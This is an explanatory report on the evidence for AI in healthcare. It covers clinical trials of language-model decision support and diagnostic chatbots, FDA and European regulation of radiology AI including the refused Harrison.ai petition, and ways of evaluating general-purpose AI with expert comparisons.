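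Nobody yet knows whether using AI in breast screening will reduce deaths from breast cancer. These deaths are uncommon in a screened population and often come many years after diagnosis. If 2 in 1,000 women would die of the disease over ten years and AI prevented a tenth of these deaths, a trial would need roughly 750,000 women in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have already started using AI in screening, so women from the control group will increasingly be screened with AI too, making the groups more alike over time.

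### Language models with real patients

Five recent studies tested language models during or just before real medical visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) and *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) each report a study at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in two Nigerian clinics.

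The other two studies tested chatbots that talk to patients. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE, which asks patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google chatbot that helps people prepare for an appointment.

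| Study | What the researchers randomised | Main endpoint | Effect | Did patients fare better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Clinicians within each clinic | Errors that physicians found in the visit notes | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Clinicians | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (0.55–1.08) | No significant difference |
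| Abaluck and colleagues | The order in which a physician rated plans made with and without AI | Errors and harm, judged by a physician who had examined the patient | Share of plans with an error 0.9 points lower with AI, from 64.2%; not significant | Not tested, because the advice never affected treatment |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Nothing; every patient used the AI | Safety, quality of the conversation, and users' experience | No safety stops in 100 conversations | Not tested |
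| Tan and colleagues | Members of the public | How prepared people felt | 73.8% felt prepared, against 57.0% with a basic chatbot | Not tested |

### Better notes in Nairobi

Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the visit record to OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. It then shows a green mark for no concerns, a yellow mark for optional advice, or a red mark that opens a warning the clinician must acknowledge. The clinician makes the final decision.

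In the 2025 study of 39,849 visits, 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The fall in errors is encouraging, but the raters saw only what the clinicians had written down. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can reduce the errors visible in those notes without improving care by the same amount. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

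The estimated benefit also depended on the rater. Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the visits as well, and its grades implied 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors, a larger benefit than the physicians' grades did. OpenAI, which makes both models, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The 2026 trial followed up 9,347 patients by phone on days 3 and 14. Treatment failure meant a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Expert reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI, and their odds of judging a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with AI. But Agweyu and colleagues found no significant reduction in treatment failure.

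Failures were slightly more common with AI, but adjusting for clinics and clinicians gives an odds ratio that favours it. The two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. If failures were more common at clinics like that one, the raw rates would be biased against the AI. After adjustment, the results leaned towards the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, so a small benefit is plausible.

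The trial was too small to confirm a modest fall in failures. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice that clinicians can ignore. The control group's failure rate was almost exactly the 2% they had planned for, although they attribute some of the uncertainty to fewer failures than expected. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.6% would take nearly 60,000 patients, by the usual formula with their allowances for clustering and dropout.

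Reviewers judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert responses to be definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed only 19.5% of them fully and 57.3% partly. This limits how much a better model could achieve unless more clinicians also act on its advice.

Penda's experience also shows why a small safety audit can mislead. The network's own audit of 100 cases, 99 of them usable, found no harmful advice from an earlier version of the tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a review of 1,469 records from 2024, reports actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, the chance of finding none in the first audit would have been less than 1 in 1,000. The reviewers probably used different standards, or the system or its cases had changed.

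### A second opinion from someone who saw the patient

Abaluck and colleagues addressed the weakness of judging care from notes. A health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after feedback from a language model. A physician at the clinic independently examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment, then rated both plans, with labels that didn't reveal which was the revised one.

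The tool was a success by most indirect measures. Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. Academic physicians who read the notes for 59 selected patients found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. The physicians who had examined the same 59 patients found a reduction of only about 4 points, which was not statistically significant.

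The findings on laboratory testing were similarly mixed. The researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia, whether or not anyone had ordered the tests. With the model's help, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests for patients without malaria, but more tests for the other two conditions in patients who didn't have them. They missed about as many cases as before. For anaemia, the share of patients with a missed positive test went from 10.0% to 9.8%.

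The academic reviewers may have been right about some patients. They had more training than the clinic's physicians, and much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, where the reviewers saw more value in the additional treatment. But the physicians had met the patients and may have had a better idea of who would benefit from more aggressive treatment, so we can't tell from the notes alone who was right.

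Because of a software error, physicians in the first weeks of the study always saw the plan made without AI before the one made with it. Once the order was randomised, the researchers estimated that physicians found an error about 2.7 percentage points more often in whichever plan they saw first. That is three times the estimated effect of the AI, so a fixed order alone could have created an apparent benefit.

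### A diagnostic chatbot in Boston

AMIE's diagnostic reasoning had already been comparable to primary care physicians', and sometimes better, in simulated consultations with actors. Brodeur and colleagues then tested it with 100 patients who had booked urgent appointments at a Boston clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the appointment while a physician watched on a shared screen. The doctor at the appointment received the transcript and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses.

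Ninety-eight patients went on to their appointments. Eight weeks later, reviewers established each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE had listed that diagnosis among its possibilities in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Blinded physicians rated AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors' about equally, but rated the doctors' management plans as more practical and cost-effective. The simulations were therefore a fair guide to how well AMIE could diagnose, but a weaker guide to how well it could plan care that a clinic could deliver.

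The 90% figure may be somewhat too high. In 52 of the 98 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it depended on a doctor's judgement. Doctors could read AMIE's list before the visit, and if the list influenced them, the reference standard was no longer independent of the AI. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, and the study excluded people who could chat only on a mobile phone.

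The supervising physicians never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, though they spoke up in three to clarify or correct something. With a sample of that size, the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. The patients also knew that a physician was supervising, and they might behave differently without one.

According to Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026), The Lancet published a study of AMIE in a Boston primary care clinic in October 2026. Testing whether AI improves these relationships would take a comparison group, which the study lacked. Patients who volunteer to talk to an AI and then get extra attention from a physician might feel better about their care for several reasons.

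Both groups in Tan and colleagues' trial used the same underlying model, so the trial compared a structured conversation with a basic one and had no group without AI. It also relied on the opinions of clinicians, who found the structured chatbot's preparation more comprehensive, and of users, who felt better prepared. The two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated. A developer therefore can't assume that clinicians would consider a conversation thorough because users like it, or that either rating predicts a better visit.

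### Cost and rare outcomes

Trials are expensive, especially when the most important outcomes are rare. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, and those involved decided not to extend the trial. Researchers can choose a more common outcome, but this involves a trade-off. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that a change in a minor measure is easier to attribute to the AI, while mortality matters far more but depends on many other things.

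Registry-based trials reduce the cost of studying large numbers of patients. Researchers randomise patients or clinics, then take the outcomes from records that the health service already keeps, such as a cancer registry. This works well when the records are complete. The first Penda study similarly used routine follow-up calls, but had outcome data for only about 39% of visits.

Even when recruitment is easy, a trial may yield little useful data. Tan and colleagues randomised 5,960 people through a phone app, but only 802 had a conversation that qualified for the analysis. The two-week follow-up survey covered 95 conversations.

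Randomising clinicians or whole clinics, known as cluster randomisation, is often easier than randomising patients. It also prevents clinicians from applying what they learn from the AI to patients in the control group. During the first Penda study, the share of AI-group visits in which the tool initially raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians had learned to avoid the errors that triggered it.

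The drawback is that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less information. If each clinician sees m patients whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many patients as it would if outcomes were independent. The 2026 Penda trial planned for about 90 patients per clinician and a factor of 1.5, which implies a correlation of only 0.006. Even so, by that estimate its 9,347 patients provided about as much information as 6,200 independent ones.

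### Testing before and during introduction

Hospitals can test an AI before it affects anyone by using silent running, also called shadow mode. The AI processes live cases, but nobody treating the patients sees its output. This shows how often the AI would raise an alert, how it handles missing information and whether its threshold suits local patients, but not how clinicians will respond.

Penda also used silent running as a comparison. In its 2025 study, the tool ran unseen for clinicians in the control group, so Penda could count the visits that would have ended with an unresolved red alert. After the first month, such visits were only slightly less common among clinicians who could see the alerts. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them generally good, and responded with coaching and individual feedback, whereas without the silent comparison its managers might have blamed the model.

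The coaching also affects how far the results apply elsewhere. The 2025 study tested the tool together with an active effort to get clinicians to use it, while the 2026 trial added no incentives for using it. A clinic that turns on the software without coaching would probably get results closer to those of the 2026 trial.

A stepped introduction suits organisations that intend to adopt an AI everywhere but can't do so at once. All sites start without it, and groups switch over in a random order. Suppose 12 clinics adopt an AI, three per quarter, while a new training course reduces errors at all of them from 30% to 24% over the year. In a before-and-after comparison, that fall would look like an effect of the AI. Comparing clinics that have the AI with clinics still waiting for it in the same quarter would avoid this mistake, because the training affects both groups.

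An organisation that is introducing an AI system clinic by clinic can run a randomised trial with little extra work, by randomising the order in which clinics switch over and recording the results. But the comparison ends when the last clinics switch, so the design is poor at measuring outcomes that take years to appear.

### When the version is already out of date

MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021, and its interval-cancer results appeared in January 2026. Language models change faster than that. The 2026 Penda trial used GPT-4o, and the Nigerian study used GPT-4 (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025, *Reproducibility package for Can LLMs Improve Healthcare Delivery?*). Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what the technology can do. The AMIE researchers switched to a faster model halfway through their study to reduce delays.

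Reporting some endpoints early shortens the wait for trial results. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial. Its researchers used an AI to find women with a clear mammogram but a high risk score, then randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to have an MRI or not. The main endpoint, advanced cancer, takes 27 months to measure, but the protocol provided for earlier reporting of the cancers found by MRI. MASAI's early safety analysis served a similar purpose.

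A trial of an old version of a model also remains partly informative. The new version may give better advice, but clinicians who fully followed only a fifth of the old version's warnings won't necessarily follow many more from the new one. A hospital can check how much has changed by running both versions on the same patients, with the new version's alerts hidden from clinicians. If the two raise similar alerts and the new version makes fewer mistakes, the old trial is still a reasonable guide. If the new version raises twice as many alerts, clinicians may start ignoring them, and the hospital needs new evidence about how they respond.

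Hospitals could test each major update by giving it to a randomly chosen half of their clinicians a month or two before the others, then comparing the two groups' decisions and their patients' outcomes. A comparison at one hospital would be too small to detect rare harms, but hospitals using the same product could pool their results.

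## What regulators require of diagnostic AI

Most diagnostic AI reaches hospitals without a trial like MASAI, because regulators seldom ask for one. In the United States, the FDA bases the evidence it asks for on what the maker claims the software does. Software that only changes the order in which radiologists open scans needs different tests from software that estimates whether a lump is cancer.

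### What each type of software must show

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes (Federal Register, 2025). General controls, such as registering the product, are enough for class I. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which can include performance standards or monitoring after sale. Class III devices need premarket approval, the strictest route, because the FDA knows too little about them to rely on controls alone. All four types of radiology software in the table are class II.

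| Type | What the software does | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Alerts staff to a suspected urgent case, such as a brain haemorrhage, or moves it up the queue | Standalone accuracy, and effective triage, such as a shorter wait for urgent scans |
| Detection | Marks places on an image that may be abnormal, such as lung nodules | Standalone accuracy, and better performance by readers who use it |
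| Diagnosis | Assesses a finding, for example by giving the probability that a lump is cancer | The same as for detection |
| Detection and diagnosis | Marks findings and assesses them | The same as for detection |

The American College of Radiology, a professional association, says the rules for software that detects, diagnoses or does both all require "improved reader performance". The FDA commonly recommends a reader study to show this, but the regulations don't specify a method, so a maker could propose another.

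Triage software does not have to meet that requirement because a radiologist still reads every scan. It can still harm patients by making them wait longer. Suppose a radiologist takes six minutes per scan and a patient with a haemorrhage is fifth in the queue. The patient would normally wait 24 minutes, but if the software misses the haemorrhage and moves three later scans ahead, the wait becomes 42 minutes. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan also knows why the software flagged it, and this may affect the reading in ways that a test of waiting times would not measure.

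### Clearance by equivalence

Makers of these products usually go through the 510(k) route. A maker notifies the FDA before selling a device, and may not sell it until the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed device, called the predicate. The FDA's 2022 guidance on 510(k) submissions for detection software covers comparisons with the predicate, both for the software's standalone performance and for its performance with clinicians.

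Equivalence to a predicate is a weaker claim than benefit to patients, because the predicate itself may never have been shown to help them. Small losses could also add up. If each new product could pass with an AUC 0.02 below its predicate's, the AUC could fall from 0.90 to 0.80 in five generations. For detection and diagnosis software, the rule on reader performance limits this risk by requiring every product to improve on unaided reading, regardless of how well its predicate performed.

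That rule requires makers to provide evidence up to level 3 of Fryback and Thornbury's scheme, which means showing that clinicians' judgement improves. They don't have to show that treatment changes or that patients live longer. A cleared product may change treatment and extend lives, but a hospital can't infer either from the clearance.

Few makers seem to go further voluntarily. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, published in PLOS Digital Health, Lunde (2026) used the FDA's database and an American College of Radiology catalogue to list every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. Lunde then searched the public trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov and the medical paper index PubMed for studies of those devices.

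| | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| With posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| With a peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmissions | 3 | 0.2% |

Lunde's count of 12 publications looks too low to cover all research on these devices, because Antonissen and colleagues found papers on about two-thirds of the European products they examined. The count probably includes only papers tied to the registered trials. A search of one registry can also miss trials registered elsewhere, or trials whose entries don't name the product.

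The denominator is also broad, because it covers all AI devices, including software that sharpens an image or measures a tumour and may not need a trial with deaths as the endpoint. But even if Lunde missed nine out of every ten devices with outcome evidence, the true number would be about 30, or 2% of the total, so such evidence would still be rare.

### Updates agreed in advance

A 510(k) covers one version of a product, but makers of AI update their software often, as Vara did during the German screening study. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can release updates that follow the plan without a new submission.

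Suppose a company sells software that marks lung nodules and expects hospitals to buy a new model of scanner. Its plan could commit it to retraining the software on images from that scanner, testing the result on 500 unseen cases, and releasing it only if sensitivity stays within two percentage points of the original version's. If the update fails, the company keeps the old version. Extending the software to detect collapsed lungs would be much harder to fit into such a plan, because it changes the intended use and would require new cases, a new reference standard and perhaps a new reader study.

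In a comment to the FDA, RSNA (2026) complained that these plans are voluntary and that makers use them inconsistently. It asked the FDA to make them mandatory, to require a full version history for each product, and to let radiologists report performance problems directly to the agency. A hospital that uses several AI products may notice problems that no single maker can see.

### Harrison.ai's petition

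In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the FDA to let makers that already had a clearance launch further radiology AI without a new 510(k) submission. Carey explains in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that a maker with a clearance for detection, diagnosis or combined software could launch new products of any of those three types, while a triage clearance would only allow further triage products.

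The special controls, including the requirement to improve reader performance, would have stayed in force. But each maker would have chosen its own way of meeting them, and the FDA would not have checked the evidence before sale. In return, makers would have monitored their products in use, made instructions available inside the software, and sold only to sites that trained their staff. *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI* estimates that the affected categories account for about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

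Harrison.ai bases its case on a shortage of radiologists and the slow adoption of AI in the United States. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, an article by the company, cites a projected shortage of up to 42,000 US radiologists by 2033 and an estimate that AI assists with only about 1% of US diagnostic radiology tasks. The company sells software abroad that looks for more than 100 findings on a chest X-ray, while its nine US clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CT scans.

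The company blames reader studies for much of this difference, and a rough calculation supports its claim. The median study in Zhao and colleagues' review had about 160 cases, half of them with cancer, and between five and six readers. Six readers reading every case twice would produce 1,920 readings. A study with 80 positive cases for each of 100 findings would need up to 8,000 positive cases and 96,000 readings, before adding any healthy patients. Including patients with several findings would reduce these numbers, but the study would still cost far more than most companies could afford.

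Testing all the findings together would be cheaper, but it could hide serious weaknesses. If an AI has a sensitivity of 95% for 95 findings and 40% for the other five, its average is still 92%. Those five might be the ones that radiologists most need help with.

The shortage of radiologists is a weaker argument than it looks. Software has to save time to relieve the shortage, and software that marks more findings can give radiologists more to check. The MASAI trial saved time mainly by dropping the second reader from most examinations, but most US mammograms already have only one reader.

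### The comments

The FDA asked for comments by February 27, 2026, and received more than 45, most of them opposed. RSNA warned that an AI's failures can go unnoticed. When an AI misses a tumour, the result looks normal, whereas a broken scanner is usually obvious. RSNA also argued that success with mammograms is weak evidence that an AI will succeed with lung nodules or brain scans, where the images, patients and typical errors differ.

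The National Center for Health Research's *NCHR Written Comment on Exempting AI and Computer-Assisted Medical Devices* (2026) makes a broader objection. The think tank noted that radiologists widely adopted computer-aided detection in mammography before there was good evidence that it helped patients. It wanted makers of any exempted product that influences diagnosis to provide prospective evidence that the product benefits patients. That is a much higher standard than the 510(k) route applies now, so the think tank was criticizing the existing system as well as the petition.

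The American College of Radiology (2026) was more open to an exemption and set out conditions under which it might work. Makers would have to publish a summary of each product's performance, since the public 510(k) summaries would disappear, and sell only to sites that send results to an independent national registry. The college runs such a registry, so it has an interest in this proposal, but independent monitoring would address one of the main objections to letting makers check their own products.

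Its members also worried about who would validate and monitor AI, since radiology practices receive no dedicated payment for this work. A large teaching hospital might do it anyway, but a small practice would have to rely on the maker's claims.

More surprisingly, the college suggested that standalone tests might replace proof of improved reader performance if the software were restricted to people qualified to read the images unaided. Harrison.ai later endorsed a similar suggestion from another comment, arguing that clinicians routinely verify an AI's output. The experiments on people working with AI give good reasons to doubt this. Standalone tests would not have shown that wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues, or that the accurate AI in the chest X-ray experiment didn't make radiologists more accurate on average.

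Companies were divided over the petition, according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. Lunit and Quibim supported it, and Lunit argued that repeating the process for every small update or new type of lesion adds little safety. RevealDx, which had just won its own clearance, asked the FDA to reject the petition entirely, arguing that monitoring after sale is still unproven. The Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging called the proposal "a dangerous gamble with patient lives".

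### Why the FDA refused

By law, a petition of this kind counts as granted if the FDA does not respond within 180 days. The agency refused it on April 1, 2026, about three weeks before that deadline. Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, reports that the agency argued that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the law did not allow it.

One of the FDA's reasons was that a maker's competence with one device does not carry over to the next. According to the agency's letter, quoted by Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the maker needs to understand a new clinical workflow, collect representative cases and find a suitable reference standard for each one. The FDA also rejected the idea that detection and diagnosis software are interchangeable. Testing whether software finds a lump requires different methods from testing whether it correctly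 scores a lump that the radiologist has already selected.

The FDA supported this with its own records of all the devices it had cleared over several years under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis. It had put all of these submissions on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the makers already had a clearance for similar software.

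Harrison.ai cites the same figure as evidence that the FDA asks for the wrong things. Its article describes testing problems in "most cases", whereas Carey reports them in every case. The figure alone doesn't show whether Harrison.ai is right. The review protected patients if makers had to fix their software or narrow their claims during the hold, but it mostly caused delay if they only had to reformat their results. The figure also leaves out products that the FDA never cleared, which may have had the worst problems.

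The agency's other main reason was that a radiologist often doesn't know the truth about an individual patient when reading the images. The FDA may exempt a class II device if users would readily detect harmful changes before they caused harm, and the petition argued that radiologists could do this by looking at the images. But when software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, often only a biopsy can show whether the mark was right.

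This is a strong objection, and it also applies to monitoring. As the earlier example of drift showed, a screening service may need hundreds of thousands of mammograms to detect a modest fall in sensitivity. A national registry could collect them much faster than one hospital, but many women would already have had their mammograms read with the weaker software. Carey reports that the petition also gave the FDA no way to evaluate each maker's monitoring plan.

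The FDA suggested that makers use change control plans and discuss their studies with the agency before starting them. Harrison.ai answered that these plans don't solve its main problem, because a maker still needs the original evidence for every finding. The complaint seems fair, and the refusal left it largely unresolved. One compromise would be to require standalone results for every finding, but a reader study only for a sample that includes the rarest and most dangerous findings. The FDA would have to choose the sample, because makers could otherwise pick the findings on which their software helps most.

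Harrison.ai also suggested that the FDA systematically track how often makers remove findings from a product in response to the agency's feedback. The FDA counts withdrawn and rejected submissions, but does not systematically track these removals. Tracking them would show how much software the review keeps from patients, and researchers could then check whether the missing functions work well elsewhere.

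### Software that the FDA does not review

Some software avoids these requirements because it doesn't count as a medical device. Congress created an exemption for decision support in 2016. The law firms Cooley and Arnold & Porter describe its conditions in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), respectively. The software may not process medical images. It must support a health professional and let them review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

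In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is "clinically appropriate". Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA did not say how a developer should decide when that is the case.

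Under the revised policy, software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a summary with a diagnostic recommendation may avoid enforcement if a professional checks the result, but software that produces findings from the image itself remains a device, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). This distinction is sensible because a radiologist can compare a summary with findings they have just written, but can check a finding only by reading the image again. The firm adds that the FDA can reconsider enforcement if a product turns out to need more control.

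JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that, a day after revising the guidance, the FDA withdrew an older document on the clinical evaluation of software devices. The special controls for radiology software are regulations, so withdrawing guidance does not remove them.

### Software that drafts whole reports

Several companies are developing software that reads an image and drafts the full report for a radiologist to edit. In June, Aidoc announced an FDA breakthrough device designation for First Read, its product for chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). Harrison.ai announced the same designation in November for software that also uses earlier images and the patient's history.

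The FDA grants breakthrough designation to devices that could treat or diagnose a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating condition more effectively and that meet a further criterion, such as having no approved alternative. The maker gets earlier and more frequent advice from the FDA and priority when it submits its evidence, but it must still provide that evidence and may not sell the device until the FDA authorises it. According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), only 16% of designated devices have received marketing authorisation, though some of the others are recent and may still receive it.

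The company announced that radiologists in a pilot reader study took 49% less time to report when they saw the draft (interval 43% to 54%). It also said that in a separate internal test on 14 important findings, the draft contained on average 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed.

The second figure describes the draft alone. A radiologist might delete a correct finding, as radiologists often disregarded correct advice in earlier experiments. The figure also leaves out the opposite error, where the draft omits something the radiologist would have found. Someone who edits a fluent, normal-looking report may search the image less thoroughly than someone who writes one from scratch. A large time saving makes this more worrying, because some of it may come from radiologists spending less time looking at the image. The most useful study would compare final reports written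 with and without the draft, and count the dangerous errors of both kinds.

By September 2026, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none that used generative AI, MedTech Dive reports. A device can still be cleared if it is built on a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. DeepHealth announced a 510(k) clearance that month for chest X-ray software built on one, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). That software only detects and locates suspected abnormalities, so researchers can score its marks in the usual way. A written report can be wrong in far more ways, such as describing the right finding in the wrong place or with misplaced certainty.

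In August, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not guidance and does not commit the agency to any policy. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA is considering an approach loosely modelled on how doctors qualify. A maker would first run benchmarks, then confirm the results in a clinical setting. The FDA would evaluate the finished product rather than the foundation model alone.

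In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) says the clinical step could range from tests on stored patient records to silent running or a prospective study. How much evidence a product needs would depend on how independently it acts and how serious its errors could be. Lenz notes that the paper doesn't explain how makers should set the standard a product has to meet. For a draft report, setting that standard means deciding how many dangerous omissions are acceptable, which is harder than choosing a benchmark.

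The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. In April it refused a similar proposal from Harrison.ai, under which it would not have seen the evidence before sale. Under the approach it is now asking about, it would still review each product and decide how much uncertainty to allow. Lenz, who advises device makers, says the agency has in practice been reluctant to make this trade.

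Developers can distribute a model that interprets images without presenting it as a finished medical product, and leave hospitals to adapt it. In a petition described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners unit Mosaic petitions FDA on imaging AI regulation*, Mosaic asks the FDA to say when such a model is itself a device. Hospitals may start using these models before the FDA answers. Mosaic argues that a developer who trains and markets a model for diagnosis should be responsible for it even if a hospital fine-tunes it later. Its parent company's own reporting software goes through the FDA, so Mosaic would gain if competitors had to do the same.

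### Europe and the United Kingdom

In its petition, Harrison.ai cites Europe as a place where patients get better access to AI. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, most diagnostic software needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national government has designated to assess devices. The maker has to provide clinical evidence that suits the product's intended purpose, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a reader study for detection software.

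This flexibility makes it easier to certify a product that covers many findings, but a certificate then provides less evidence of how the software affects its users. Antonissen and colleagues found public evidence of such effects, or any further benefit, for fewer than a third of certified products. Wider availability in Europe therefore doesn't show that American patients are missing a proven benefit, though they may be missing a real benefit that hasn't been proven.

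The EU's AI Act adds duties on training data, record-keeping and human oversight for AI in devices that need a notified body's certificate. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year. They mostly concern how a maker builds and controls its system, so they won't by themselves produce evidence that patients benefit.

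In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency decides which devices companies may sell, and it still accepts many products with European certificates. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the health service on what is worth using. Under its evidence standards for digital products, products with riskier functions need stronger evidence. The standards also cover value for money. Buyers can use them to decide what to pay for, but they don't control what companies may sell.

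The two bodies can reach different conclusions about the same kind of software. In 2023, NICE called for more research before the health service adopted AI for chest X-rays of patients referred by family doctors with possible lung cancer, even though companies could already sell such products legally. A hospital in the United States has to decide largely by itself whether to adopt an AI product, often with little evidence beyond the product's 510(k) summary.

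## How far the medical model fits general-purpose AI

The maker of software that marks lung nodules says what the software is for, so the FDA can ask for evidence about that use. Developers of general-purpose models usually make no such statement. One person uses a model to draft a contract, another asks it about chest pain, and a third lets it run a computer unattended. No reader study could cover all these uses, but much of the medical approach still works once someone makes a specific claim.

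### Licensing uses instead of models

A company that uses a frontier model to build a tool for writing hospital discharge summaries can state the tool's task, users and setting. A regulator could therefore license that use without judging everything else the model can do. The FDA is considering a similar approach for generative AI in medicine.

Raman and colleagues also want checks for each deployment, because people use the same model for different tasks. Their staged evaluation starts with the benchmark closest to the planned use. Practitioners then collect some real conversations, compare them with the benchmark's cases and fix the largest problems. They study how people act on the AI's answers last, and only if the result could matter and no earlier study has settled the question. A public database of trials would let one hospital rely on another's findings.

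These savings matter because human studies of expert work are slow. The 1,920 readings in a typical cancer study would take about 37 hours at 70 seconds each. Each task in GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, takes an expert seven hours on average, so a study of the same size would take one person nearly seven years. A large developer could pay for a few such studies in high-stakes fields, but probably not for one in each of GDPval's 44 occupations for every model it released.

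Licensing developers' claims also leaves out uses they make no claims about. Someone who asks a general chatbot about chest pain may rely on the answer even if the developer does not market the chatbot for medicine. Developers can often tell from their own records which risky uses are common, so a regulator could demand evidence about those uses without waiting for a claim.

### Comparing work without a right answer

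A biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right, but no equivalent test exists for a marketing plan. GDPval uses blinded expert comparison instead. Professionals from the relevant occupation see a request and its files, then rank unlabelled pieces of work, one of which was made by a human expert.

The blinding is imperfect. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A grader who dislikes AI, or one particular AI, could act on these clues.

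A single win rate also combines qualities that matter more to some buyers than to others. In the 2025 comparison, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score and did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy. A company that wants its tax calculations checked might prefer GPT-5 despite its lower score. The results would be more useful if graders rated correctness separately and flagged dangerous errors, which would take little extra work.

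Each comparison took a human grader more than an hour, so researchers have a reason to use AI judges instead. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between the experts themselves. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses GDPval tasks with an AI judge throughout its main analysis. Three AI judges agreed with one another 72% to 77% of the time, but researchers still need to check them against experts, because models may share preferences that experts don't have.

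Experts may also disagree too much to provide a usable answer key. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had ten researchers score 135 AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Four researchers scored each proposal, discussed it in pairs, and revised their scores. A researcher's preference between two proposals matched those of the other pair 53% of the time before the discussions and 49% after, about what chance would give. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. It reached 68% for these, which made up 65 of the 353 comparisons.

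Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from strong-confidence judgements in which the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that other researchers would match the label 77% of the time on the resulting 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time.

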